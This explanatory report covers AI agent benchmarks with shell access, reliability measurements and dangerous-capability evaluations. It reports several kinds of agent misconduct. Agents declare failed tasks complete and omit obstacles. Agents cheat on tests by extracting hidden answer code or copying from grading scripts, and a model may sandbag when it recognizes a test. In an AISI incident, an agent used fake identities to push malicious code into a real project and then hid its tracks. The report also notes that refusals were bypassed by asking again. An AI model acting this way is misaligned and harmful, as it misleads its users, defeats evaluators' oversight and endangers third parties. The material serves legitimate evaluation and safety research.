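Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks from seven fields, and they are much harder than those in version 2.1. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 78.9% to 21.1%. The best model on version 3.0 at launch was GPT-5.6 Sol, at 34.4%. A later list from Snorkel AI has Claude Opus 5 at 42.7% and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 at 32.4%. GLM 5.3's predecessor, GLM 5.2, scored 5.1% at launch. A separate set of scientific tasks is harder still. Claude Opus 5 had the best score on it, 30.0%, and six of the nine models that the Terminal-Bench team tested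 scored below 11%. Most of the published scores for the two newer tests come from products such as Claude Code and Codex, so they don't show how well the models do with only a shell.

Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, but 43% and 30% on two other tests that also require a shell. Scores depend heavily on which tasks the designers chose, so only changes on the same tasks can show progress.

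ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, tests whether a model can write a substantial program from scratch rather than repair an existing one.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure progress on a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then looked at how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR describes this relationship with a logistic curve:

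P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For example, if β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it runs each model six times on every task. The human times come mostly from paid professionals with about five years' experience who are new to the task, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. Horizons are measured in human working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't do every task that takes a person two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours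 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's later *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would raise annual growth from about 3.3-fold to eightfold. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

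METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. The tasks that determined the original results mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even on the larger set that followed, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

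The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, though it often rests on a few successful attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more; accounting for failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28–47%.

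A doubling of the time horizon is hard to interpret because task difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the systems find 2-minute and 30-minute tasks almost equally hard. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

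Cheating can also distort the results. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating.

Progress on these tasks may not carry over to work that a program can't check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

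### How much of the rise belongs to the shell

The rise in bash-only scores is due almost entirely to better models. Every model in mini-SWE-agent has a shell, so shell access can't explain why one scores higher than another. Bash could already run any installed program in July 2025, and the agent's second version only changed how a model sends its commands.

But some of the models' improvement is in their skill with a shell. Training can greatly improve this skill, as it did for the small model that Cheng and colleagues trained to use a computer. Bash-only leaderboards can't separate better programming from better use of bash, since solving a problem requires both.

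METR's trend is harder to interpret than the bash-only scores because METR chooses a suitable harness for each model, so some of the growth in time horizons could come from better harnesses. The earlier comparisons of METR's own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex suggest that this share of the growth is small.

When a new model with a shell outscores an old model without one, there is no single way to divide the credit between the model and the shell. Suppose an old model solves 10% of a set of problems alone and 40% with a shell, and a new model solves 50% alone and 95% with a shell. The total improvement, from the old model alone to the new model with a shell, is 85 points. If the shell comes first, it adds 30 points and the new model adds 55. If the new model comes first, it adds 40 points and the shell adds 45. The shell's contribution can also grow over time without any change to the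 shell, because newer models make better use of it.

Calculating the gain from shell access requires scores for the same models with and without a shell. All 88 of Vals AI's scores come from agents that could run commands, so they can't be used to calculate it. The Terminal-Bench results don't help either, since a model without a shell would score zero on those tasks. The 2024 SWE-agent experiment included both kinds of score, and GPT-4 Turbo solved four times as many problems with a bare shell as without one. But this is poor evidence about current models, which can reason for longer and fit far more code in their context windows.

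Repeating that experiment on SWE-bench Verified today would probably understate what the shell adds. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 reproduced the substance of an original fix after reading only a fragment of the problem description. It had no shell, and its prompt did not include the code. A model that remembers fixes can score well without a shell even if it cannot solve unfamiliar problems that way, so a fair comparison would need problems newer than the model.

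Scores also depend on the rest of the test setup. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, then reran key models. It reports that this "led to model performance improving significantly", but gives no before-and-after figures. It made the changes together, so the results can't show how much each one mattered.

The new setup gives models bash and two file-editing tools, and after every turn shows them how many tokens they have left. A run can use up to 2 million new tokens, plus 20 million tokens of history that the model rereads on later turns. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only when something went wrong, such as an agent getting stuck in a loop. Because of the upgrade, Epoch AI's default chart leaves out all earlier results. Combining the old and new results would show a jump in February 2026 that did not come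 from better models.

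## What run logs and repeated trials show about reliability

Most benchmark scores count how many tasks an agent solved in one attempt at each. Someone who uses an agent every day also needs to know whether it would solve the same task again. Suppose an agent has a chance p of solving a particular task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

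Two agents that both average 60% can have very different pass@5 (the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts) and pass^5 (the share solved all five times). If one agent always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40, both measures are 60%. If another has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@5 is about 99% and its pass^5 is about 8%.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from repeated attempts. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. For example, five attempts contain ten pairs. If four attempts succeeded, six of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

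Real agents fall between the two extremes. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 solved about two-thirds at least once in six attempts, but only about one-third in all six. The 29.6% that Xu and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only bash is a pass^5 figure.

An agent's total score can stay steady even when the tasks it solves change. Claude Opus 5.5's total barely changed across Liu and Han's reruns, although rerunning an agent typically changed about six of the 45 outcomes (13%). If an agent solves 80% of the tasks in each of two runs and 13% of the outcomes change, it solves 73.5% in both runs and 86.5% in at least one.

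Some of this variation comes from the computers rather than the model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* covers about 154,000 runs by 38 models, with five attempts at every task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the speed of the model's servers, the number of containers on one machine, and the limits on memory and time each changed scores by 5 to 10 points. An agent can therefore fail a task it would have solved on a less busy machine.

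### Recovery from failed commands

In Mak and colleagues' simulated software company, 92.1% of the bash agents' calls succeeded, and the median task took 12.8 calls. If failures strike calls at random, the share of runs without a single failed call is

0.921^12.8 ≈ 0.35

If every call had to succeed, about 35% of tasks would pass. The agents passed 49%, averaged over the two models, so at least 14 of every 100 runs must have passed despite a failed call.

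This calculation is rough because failures may not be spread randomly across runs. An average run had about one failed call. If most of the failures occurred in a few bad runs, more than 35% of runs had none, and fewer runs had to recover from a failure to produce the observed pass rate.

The agents' behavior after errors is more direct evidence. After 76.3% of failed shell calls, the next call began with the same command. But only 0.3% of all calls repeated an earlier one exactly, so the agents usually changed something before trying again. The second try may still have failed. The count also misses some recoveries, such as when an agent runs `pwd` to see which folder it is in and then returns to its Python script.

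A high rate of successful calls poorly predicts whether an agent will finish its task. In the same company, agents with typed tools succeeded on 93.3% of calls, slightly more than the bash agents, but passed half as many tasks. Agents that could only write programs over typed tools succeeded on 65.2% of calls but still passed 27% of tasks.

Agents also undo correct work. To measure this in software repair, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compares an agent's edits at each step with the closest known fix that passed the tests:

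D = 1 − (parts of the fix in place ÷ all parts of the fix)

D starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent has reproduced the whole fix. If a fix has six parts and the agent has four in place, D is 0.33. If the agent then deletes one, D rises to 0.50. Backtracking is D minus its lowest value so far, or 0.17 in this example.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same on SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini's average backtracking peaked at 0.047 and Opus's at 0.014. Both values are small because the models usually wrote the whole fix in a single edit. Backtracking isn't always a mistake. In one run, Gemini deliberately reverted a change, found a second bug as a result, and then solved the problem. The measure also counts a correct fix as distant if it doesn't resemble any known fix.

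### Commands that succeed with wrong results

When a command ends, the shell records whether the program reported an error. A program can finish without reporting an error and still do the wrong thing. The search in the water-company example ran without an error but missed the 2024 figure because the report containing it used different words.

On APEX-Agents, the set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, many runs probably failed even though every command in them worked. The bash agents' calls succeeded 91.1% of the time, and the median task took 7.5 calls, so about half of the runs should have had no failed calls (0.911^7.5 ≈ 0.50). Only 29% of the tasks passed, so by this estimate at least 21 of every 100 runs had no failed calls but still did not pass. That number would be higher if failed calls were clustered in a few runs.

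Mak and colleagues had a language model sort the failed runs by cause. On APEX-Agents, the agents mostly failed by leaving out requirements, misapplying professional rules or definitions, or giving wrong numbers or formats. In the simulated company, agents with a shell most often failed by declaring a task complete without checking the result.

Telling agents to check their work may not be enough. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, had agents operate desktop programs such as the map editor QGIS and the 3D editor Blender through code and text commands. In 581 runs, the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file failed the test. The agent did some kind of check in all but 12 of these runs, and in 416 it independently read back the result. The counts don't show why the checks missed the errors. The checks may have tested the wrong property, such as whether an object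 existed rather than which way it faced.

An agent can also find evidence against its answer and submit the answer anyway. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry task that Kimi K3 had to solve from an image, using typed tools. It found one shortest route across the faces it could see, but a separate test of its preferred shape predicted 2,002 shortest routes. Kimi K3 submitted the shape regardless and failed after 64 calls. Its successor, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, projected each candidate shape back onto the image. The centers of the faces were typically 2 pixels off for one candidate and about 13 for the other two. It chose the closest match and was right, after 35 calls.

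### What text output leaves out

An agent that rotates a chair in Blender through text commands gets only what the commands print, which may be just a message that the rotation succeeded, whereas a person using Blender sees the result at once.

Wu and colleagues tested how much it matters that an agent can read a document's current state. They prohibited DeepSeek V4 Flash from using the commands that do this but let it use every editing command. Over 368 tasks in eight programs, its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, a loss of 44 tasks. Both figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so a user who runs the agent once should expect a lower success rate.

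The effect depended heavily on the program. Spreadsheets accounted for 23 of the 44 lost tasks and word processing for another 11. Success on spreadsheet tasks fell from 63.2% to 32.9%, while success in image editing, vector drawing and slides did not change. An edit to a spreadsheet often depends on what the cells already contain, which could explain the difference.

In one of these tasks, the chair had to face a table. With the reading commands, the agent looked up the chair's orientation, set the rotation to match, and confirmed the result in the saved scene. Without them, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees and got a message that the command had succeeded, but the chair ended up 90 degrees off.

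Sometimes the program offers no easy way to check a setting. QGIS has a function that sets the angle of a map symbol but none that returns it, so the agent has to read the value from the symbol's individual layers. None of the four QGIS releases tested had a function that returns another setting, the appearance of the markers on a shape's corners.

Letting the agent look at images has mixed results. In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on professional engineering software for jobs such as designing parts and circuit boards. The table shows scores out of 100 for command-line agents without and with an image-viewing tool, and the change in points. Some tasks came with a reference drawing.

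| Model | Tasks with a drawing | Tasks without a drawing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7 → 68.3 (+1.6) | 48.1 → 41.5 (−6.6) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 36.7 → 40.0 (+3.3) | 33.3 → 36.6 (+3.3) |
| Kimi K3 | 41.7 → 36.7 (−5.0) | 31.5 → 26.5 (−5.0) |

Scores were higher with the tool in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three. None of the differences exceeds 7 points, so chance could explain some of them. Gao and colleagues point out that an agent can use a picture to compare its model with a drawing, but not to confirm that a depth or angle is exact. They add that seeing a picture can lead the agent to make unnecessary changes. To check exact dimensions, the agent has to measure the file.

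### Runs that end too early

Some runs fail before the agent produces anything to check. In Fan and colleagues' SWE-bench tests, 32.8% of Mistral Medium 3.5's bash-only runs ended without an edit to any file.

A written plan can prevent some of these early endings. In some runs, Fan and colleagues' harness had the model keep a list of steps and showed it the list at every turn. With typed tools, the smallest Nemotron model ended 68.6% of its runs without an edit when it had no plan and 27.8% when it had one. For the middle-sized Nemotron model, the share of runs that ended without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4% with a plan. The largest Nemotron model and Mistral rarely stopped before an edit, with or without a plan.

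Calls to nonexistent tools ended 66% of the smallest Nemotron model's bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Prompts can also cause useless calls. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that a prompt with a target such as "make 50+ tool calls" made Claude models test their assumptions more, while Gemini and Grok models often issued empty calls until they reached the number. A general instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better for Gemini and Grok.

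Context window overflow is the easiest of these failures to prevent. Fan and colleagues ran four models with a harness that never shortened the history. On SWE-bench Verified, 78.7% of runs overflowed a 32,000-token window and 8.7% overflowed a 128,000-token window. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the figures were 61.0% and 12.1%. When the harness instead deleted or summarized old outputs, no run overflowed at any window size.

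Some versions of the harness saved each deleted output and gave the model a tool to retrieve it, but the models made little use of this tool. In 36 of the 64 combinations of model, benchmark, window size and harness version that included the tool, the model never called it. Scores were no better than when the harness deleted the outputs permanently.

Other runs fail because they run out of turns. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this accounted for 36% of failures on the command line and 55% of failures with a mouse and screen. For every type of task with prescribed software or a choice from a fixed list, failed runs took 1.7 to 4.0 times as many turns as successful ones. An unusually long run is therefore a reason to check what the agent is doing.

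### Professional analysis and engineering

With bash, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 30.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 28.3%. An agent passes a task only if its work meets every requirement. On average, the agents met a little under half of the requirements, so much of the failed work was partly right. Such work might be a useful draft for someone who can find the errors, but finding them may take the same expertise as doing the task.

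Liu and colleagues distinguish routine tasks, in which the agent applies stated rules (such as checking receipts against a reimbursement policy), from strategy tasks, in which it must infer something unstated (such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet). GPT-6 Astra solved 93.2% of the 148 routine tasks and 65.1% of the 43 strategy tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol solved just as many routine tasks but only 51.2% of the strategy tasks. All 27 models did worse on strategy tasks. The agents had 27 typed tools and no bare shell. Each model attempted each task only once, so these figures don't measure whether a model would succeed every time.

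Engineering projects that passed through several programs were much harder. Only 6 of 168 such runs succeeded in Gao and colleagues' tests. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into the next program. In another, the agent misnamed a column in a data file, so the next program couldn't use the file.

The prescribed workflow seems to cause much of the difficulty. Gao and colleagues also gave the models a second version of four of these projects, in which they could choose and install their own software. All 28 runs with the prescribed steps failed, while 13 of the 28 runs of the second version succeeded. The second version also had fewer conditions to meet, because the test checked only the final design and not the intermediate files.

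### Research tasks at OpenAI

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a test, which everyday work often lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks the company's researchers gave to agents. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the agents as "shaky at writing core code".

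In an earlier report with figures from January to July 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

These figures describe real work, but they come from the company that makes the agents. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may avoid those they expect an agent to fail. If so, the success rate on all research tasks of that length would be lower. The rise since March could also be partly due to changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

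### Misleading reports

An agent usually ends a run with a short summary of its work, and a busy user may read nothing else. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the agent declared the task complete at the end of 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's. In one failed run, the agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part. In another, it gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the original circuit board, then stated in its final report that the work met all the requirements.

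By a rough estimate from the published scores, at least half of the results that GPT-5.6 Sol declared complete scored zero, as did at least 40% of those that Claude Opus 5 declared complete. These were hard engineering tasks, and the agents did about half of them with a mouse and screen. On easier work, a larger share of the declarations would be true.

A model's report on its work can also mislead by omission. In its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

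Suppose an agent has to add up the repairs in five annual reports, but one of the files is missing. It correctly adds up the other four and gives the total without mentioning the gap. The run log would still contain the error message about the missing file, so a user or a program can catch such omissions by searching the log for errors. That search won't catch the misplaced channel, because the command that cut it ran without an error.

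### What to rely on

Strong models are dependable, though not infallible, at:

- finding exact names and figures in a modest collection of files
- correcting a command after an error message
- routine work with stated rules
- small software repairs with good tests

A person or a separate test should check:

- any claim that a task is complete, above all when no test exists
- spreadsheets, layouts and 3D models that the agent changed without reading them back
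- totals and summaries that depend on every file being present
- research tasks that would take a person several hours
- any task that has to succeed every time, if the agent has succeeded only once

Agents still usually fail at:

- professional analysis that must meet every requirement
- engineering projects with prescribed handoffs between programs
- writing the code that serves AI models, at least in OpenAI's own work

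## Tests of whether shell access adds dangerous abilities or conduct

The skills that make a shell agent useful can also do damage. An agent that finds and repairs a bug could instead exploit it, and an agent that installs software on its own machine could install it on someone else's. Developers and governments test models for such abilities, usually around the time of release. A common argument holds that these tests are too reassuring if the model has no tools:

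1. Tools give a model abilities that it lacks alone.
2. Some of those abilities are dangerous.
3. Anyone can cheaply add tools to a released model.
4. A test without tools therefore understates the risk of releasing the model.

The evidence supports this argument well for hacking but poorly for biology. The argument covers only what an agent can do if someone wants it to. Separate tests examine whether agents do harmful things that nobody asked for.

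### What tools add and what they cost

An early version of the argument comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or building an agent around it. Since a point on one benchmark isn't worth the same as a point on another, they converted each improvement into training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model:

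compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute that went into the model, and C′ is the compute an unimproved model would need for the same score. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, could call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the improvements in the review had a gain above 5.

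The improvements were also cheap. Any extra training typically took less than 1% of the original compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. These figures exclude salaries, and some improvements made each answer about 100 times as expensive to produce. Giving a current model a shell costs even less, because it already knows how to use bash and a harness takes about 100 lines of code.

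Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took their figures from the papers that introduced the improvements, whose authors had reason to choose favorable benchmarks. The measure also can't be applied to most shell work. No amount of extra training lets a model run a command on its own, so C′ doesn't exist, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this for agents that execute code or browse the web. Their figures support the claim that cheap tools help, but they don't show how much a shell adds to any dangerous ability.

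They advised evaluators to test each model with the best tools available and to treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggested a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of ability considered dangerous. Their example was Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks.

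### Early tests with a shell

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at ARC Evals, now METR, gave GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude shell access to see how close they were to surviving without human control. They were looking for what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, which is an AI system's ability to earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails.

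Four agents each attempted 12 tasks that the team considered easier than this. Only 9 of the 48 runs succeeded, all on four simple tasks, such as finding a password in a file system or making a phone call through an online service. In a harder task, an agent had to use a fraudulent email to steal the university password of a student who had agreed to take part. The best of the four agents researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site.

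The models had a shell, but the main obstacle was that they often repeated failed commands, misread errors or made up results. Kinniment and colleagues still warned that their results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", since further training or a better harness might turn the same model into a much more capable agent.

Hacking exercises soon showed how much a better harness could improve results. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 exercises (29%). That December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) that a fairly simple agent had solved 81 of 85 (95%).

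The two teams used different models, so the harness explains only part of that difference. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o in both harnesses. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 exercises in roughly the original harness, with ten attempts at each, and 79 in Palisade's harness, with five attempts at each, an improvement of 42 percentage points. Palisade's harness kept the full history, allowed 30 turns instead of 10, had the model write out its reasoning before each command, and had common hacking programs preinstalled.

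Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of their best agent at a time. This agent used GPT-4o for its commands and another model, o1-preview, for its plan:

| Change | Exercises solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Plan by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| No plan | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
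| GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

The extra software made little difference, and solving three or four fewer exercises could be due to chance. Using a smaller model reduced performance more than any single change to the harness did.

The models might also have seen the exercises in training. To check, the team asked the agent to submit flags without solving the exercises, and it got nine right. The full agent must have solved at least 72 of the other 76 exercises, so memorized flags can't explain its score. The agent may still have benefited from published solutions in its training data.

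All of these agents had a shell, so the experiment doesn't measure what a shell adds. It does show that a test with a poor harness missed almost half of what GPT-4o could do. A test of a model with no tools would presumably have missed more, because the model couldn't have opened the files.

The replication that ARC Evals looked for has become partly feasible. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that AI systems copied themselves without human help. In *SOCK* (2025), a command-line test of eight models, 26 of 40 combinations of model and task succeeded. But success requires much less than it did in 2023. In *SOCK*, a copy on the same machine counts as replication, and the agent doesn't have to earn money or rent a server.

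### Hacking tests in 2026

Newer models need much harder tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into step by step. The table combines results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI.

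| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's six longest single tasks (8 hours or more for an expert) | Claude Mythos Preview | all six, on every attempt |
| | GPT-5.5 | five of six, on every attempt |
| The Last Ones (range) | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (range) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy (range) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run |
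| | GPT-5.6 Sol | no runs |
| FrontierCyber (226 challenges) | GPT-6 Astra | 86 solved (38%) |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 solved (15%) |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Like Cooling Tower, it takes place on a small simulated network without active defenses. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, so the two Astra models had to find one themselves. AISI ran the models with their hacking safeguards off, so the public versions would do less.

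These results show that the model is often what limits an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol could also run commands in Zero Energy but never solved it. The same is true of some Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, included a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced no complete attacks, while the leading American models produced them in 20 of 41 tasks.

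This objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it. Although a shell doesn't make a weak model dangerous, a strong model needs one to attack a network. A developer who tested GPT-6 Astra only on written questions about hacking would have no direct evidence of whether it could break into Zero Energy.

AISI gives its agents tools, which avoids the worst underestimates, but its scores may still be too low. For shorter tasks, it uses a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, which it says understates what models can do. On the ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that scores would keep rising beyond that. In software repair, elaborate harnesses now add little for strong models. If hacking is similar, an attacker would gain more from a bigger token budget than from better tools.

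The claim that anyone can add tools matters most for models with open weights. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and block users. Once the weights are public, it can't do either of these or withdraw the model. Refusals are also a weak barrier. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks, but testers got past this just by asking again. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has roughly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matches a closed model from June on three new ranges.

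### People already have shells

A person can ask a chatbot for a command, run it on their own computer, and paste the output back. So even a model released without tools can use a shell through a willing user. On this view, direct access adds convenience but no new ability.

That is largely true for one skilled person with one target, but direct access reduces the labor involved. An agent can work unattended through an attack that would take an expert 20 hours, and an attacker can run many agents at once. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither model has finished The Last Ones in AISI's published results. Direct access also removes the person who relays commands and could refuse to run one, so all of the agent's commands run unless something in the system stops them.

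### Biology

There is much less evidence that a shell adds anything dangerous in biology. A shell agent can search the literature and run software that analyzes genes, but it can't do laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that a harness can make a model more capable in biology and can also lead it to give help that it would refuse to give without the harness. The review cites one test of AI research agents that demonstrates this.

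The human trials instead test whether people plan a biological attack better with a model than without one. The review describes two older trials. In OpenAI's, which had 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The other, by the research organization RAND, found no significant difference either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, says that newer studies suggest models help substantially more than the internet does, and that larger studies are needed to confirm this.

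In a November 2026 trial, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave 20 people without expertise five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used a new model called Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial doesn't settle the matter, because it had too few people to detect a moderate effect, one result was an extreme outlier, and there was no group without a model for comparison. Nobody tested whether the plans would work.

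How much a model helps also seems to vary by project stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the help is large for information, substantial for design, and low and uncertain for carrying out a whole project. It adds that a model may deliberately do worse if it recognizes that it is being tested, which could explain a drop in Claude Opus 4.6's result.

None of these trials varied access to a shell. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), from Meta, includes versions of two biology tests in which the model can use tools, but warns that good tools may hide differences between models. If a database lookup answers the question, a weak model and a strong one get the same score.

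### Unauthorized action in 10 of 122 runs

All of these tests ask agents to do something dangerous and measure how well they do it. In July 2026, AISI came across agents doing something dangerous that it hadn't asked for. Its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what had happened. AISI had run seven models on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' hacking safeguards off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organizations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions:

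| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases only a watchful person prevented it.

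The table's 21% rate for Mythos 5 is misleading because the nine runs behind it were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Another 43 runs might give a very different rate.

AISI's setup contributed to this behavior, because a faulty prompt led some agents to believe the task had no solution within the rules, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. This can't be the whole explanation, because other agents acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI also doesn't know when the agents understood that the people were real.

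Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents didn't need to break out of anything because AISI had given them an internet connection. A model without tools could have written the same deceptive messages but couldn't have sent them. The study shows that access lets deception reach real people, but it had no runs without tools, so it can't show whether access makes a model more inclined to deceive.

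### Cheating on tests

Some agents break the rules of a test to get a better score, and a shell gives them more ways to do it. For example, some bash agents in the simulated software company copied answers from the grading scripts.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measured how often this happens in hacking exercises. It counts as cheating any action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules and that aims at a shortcut to the goal. Another language model searched the run logs for such actions. The Decoder gives the share of runs with an attempt to cheat, from 475 runs per model:

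| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The true rates are probably higher, since the monitor misses some cases. But the figures cover every kind of cheating, including web searches for solutions and attacks on machines that weren't the target, so the rate for probing the test software for the answer must be lower. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the way a developer trains a model matters more.

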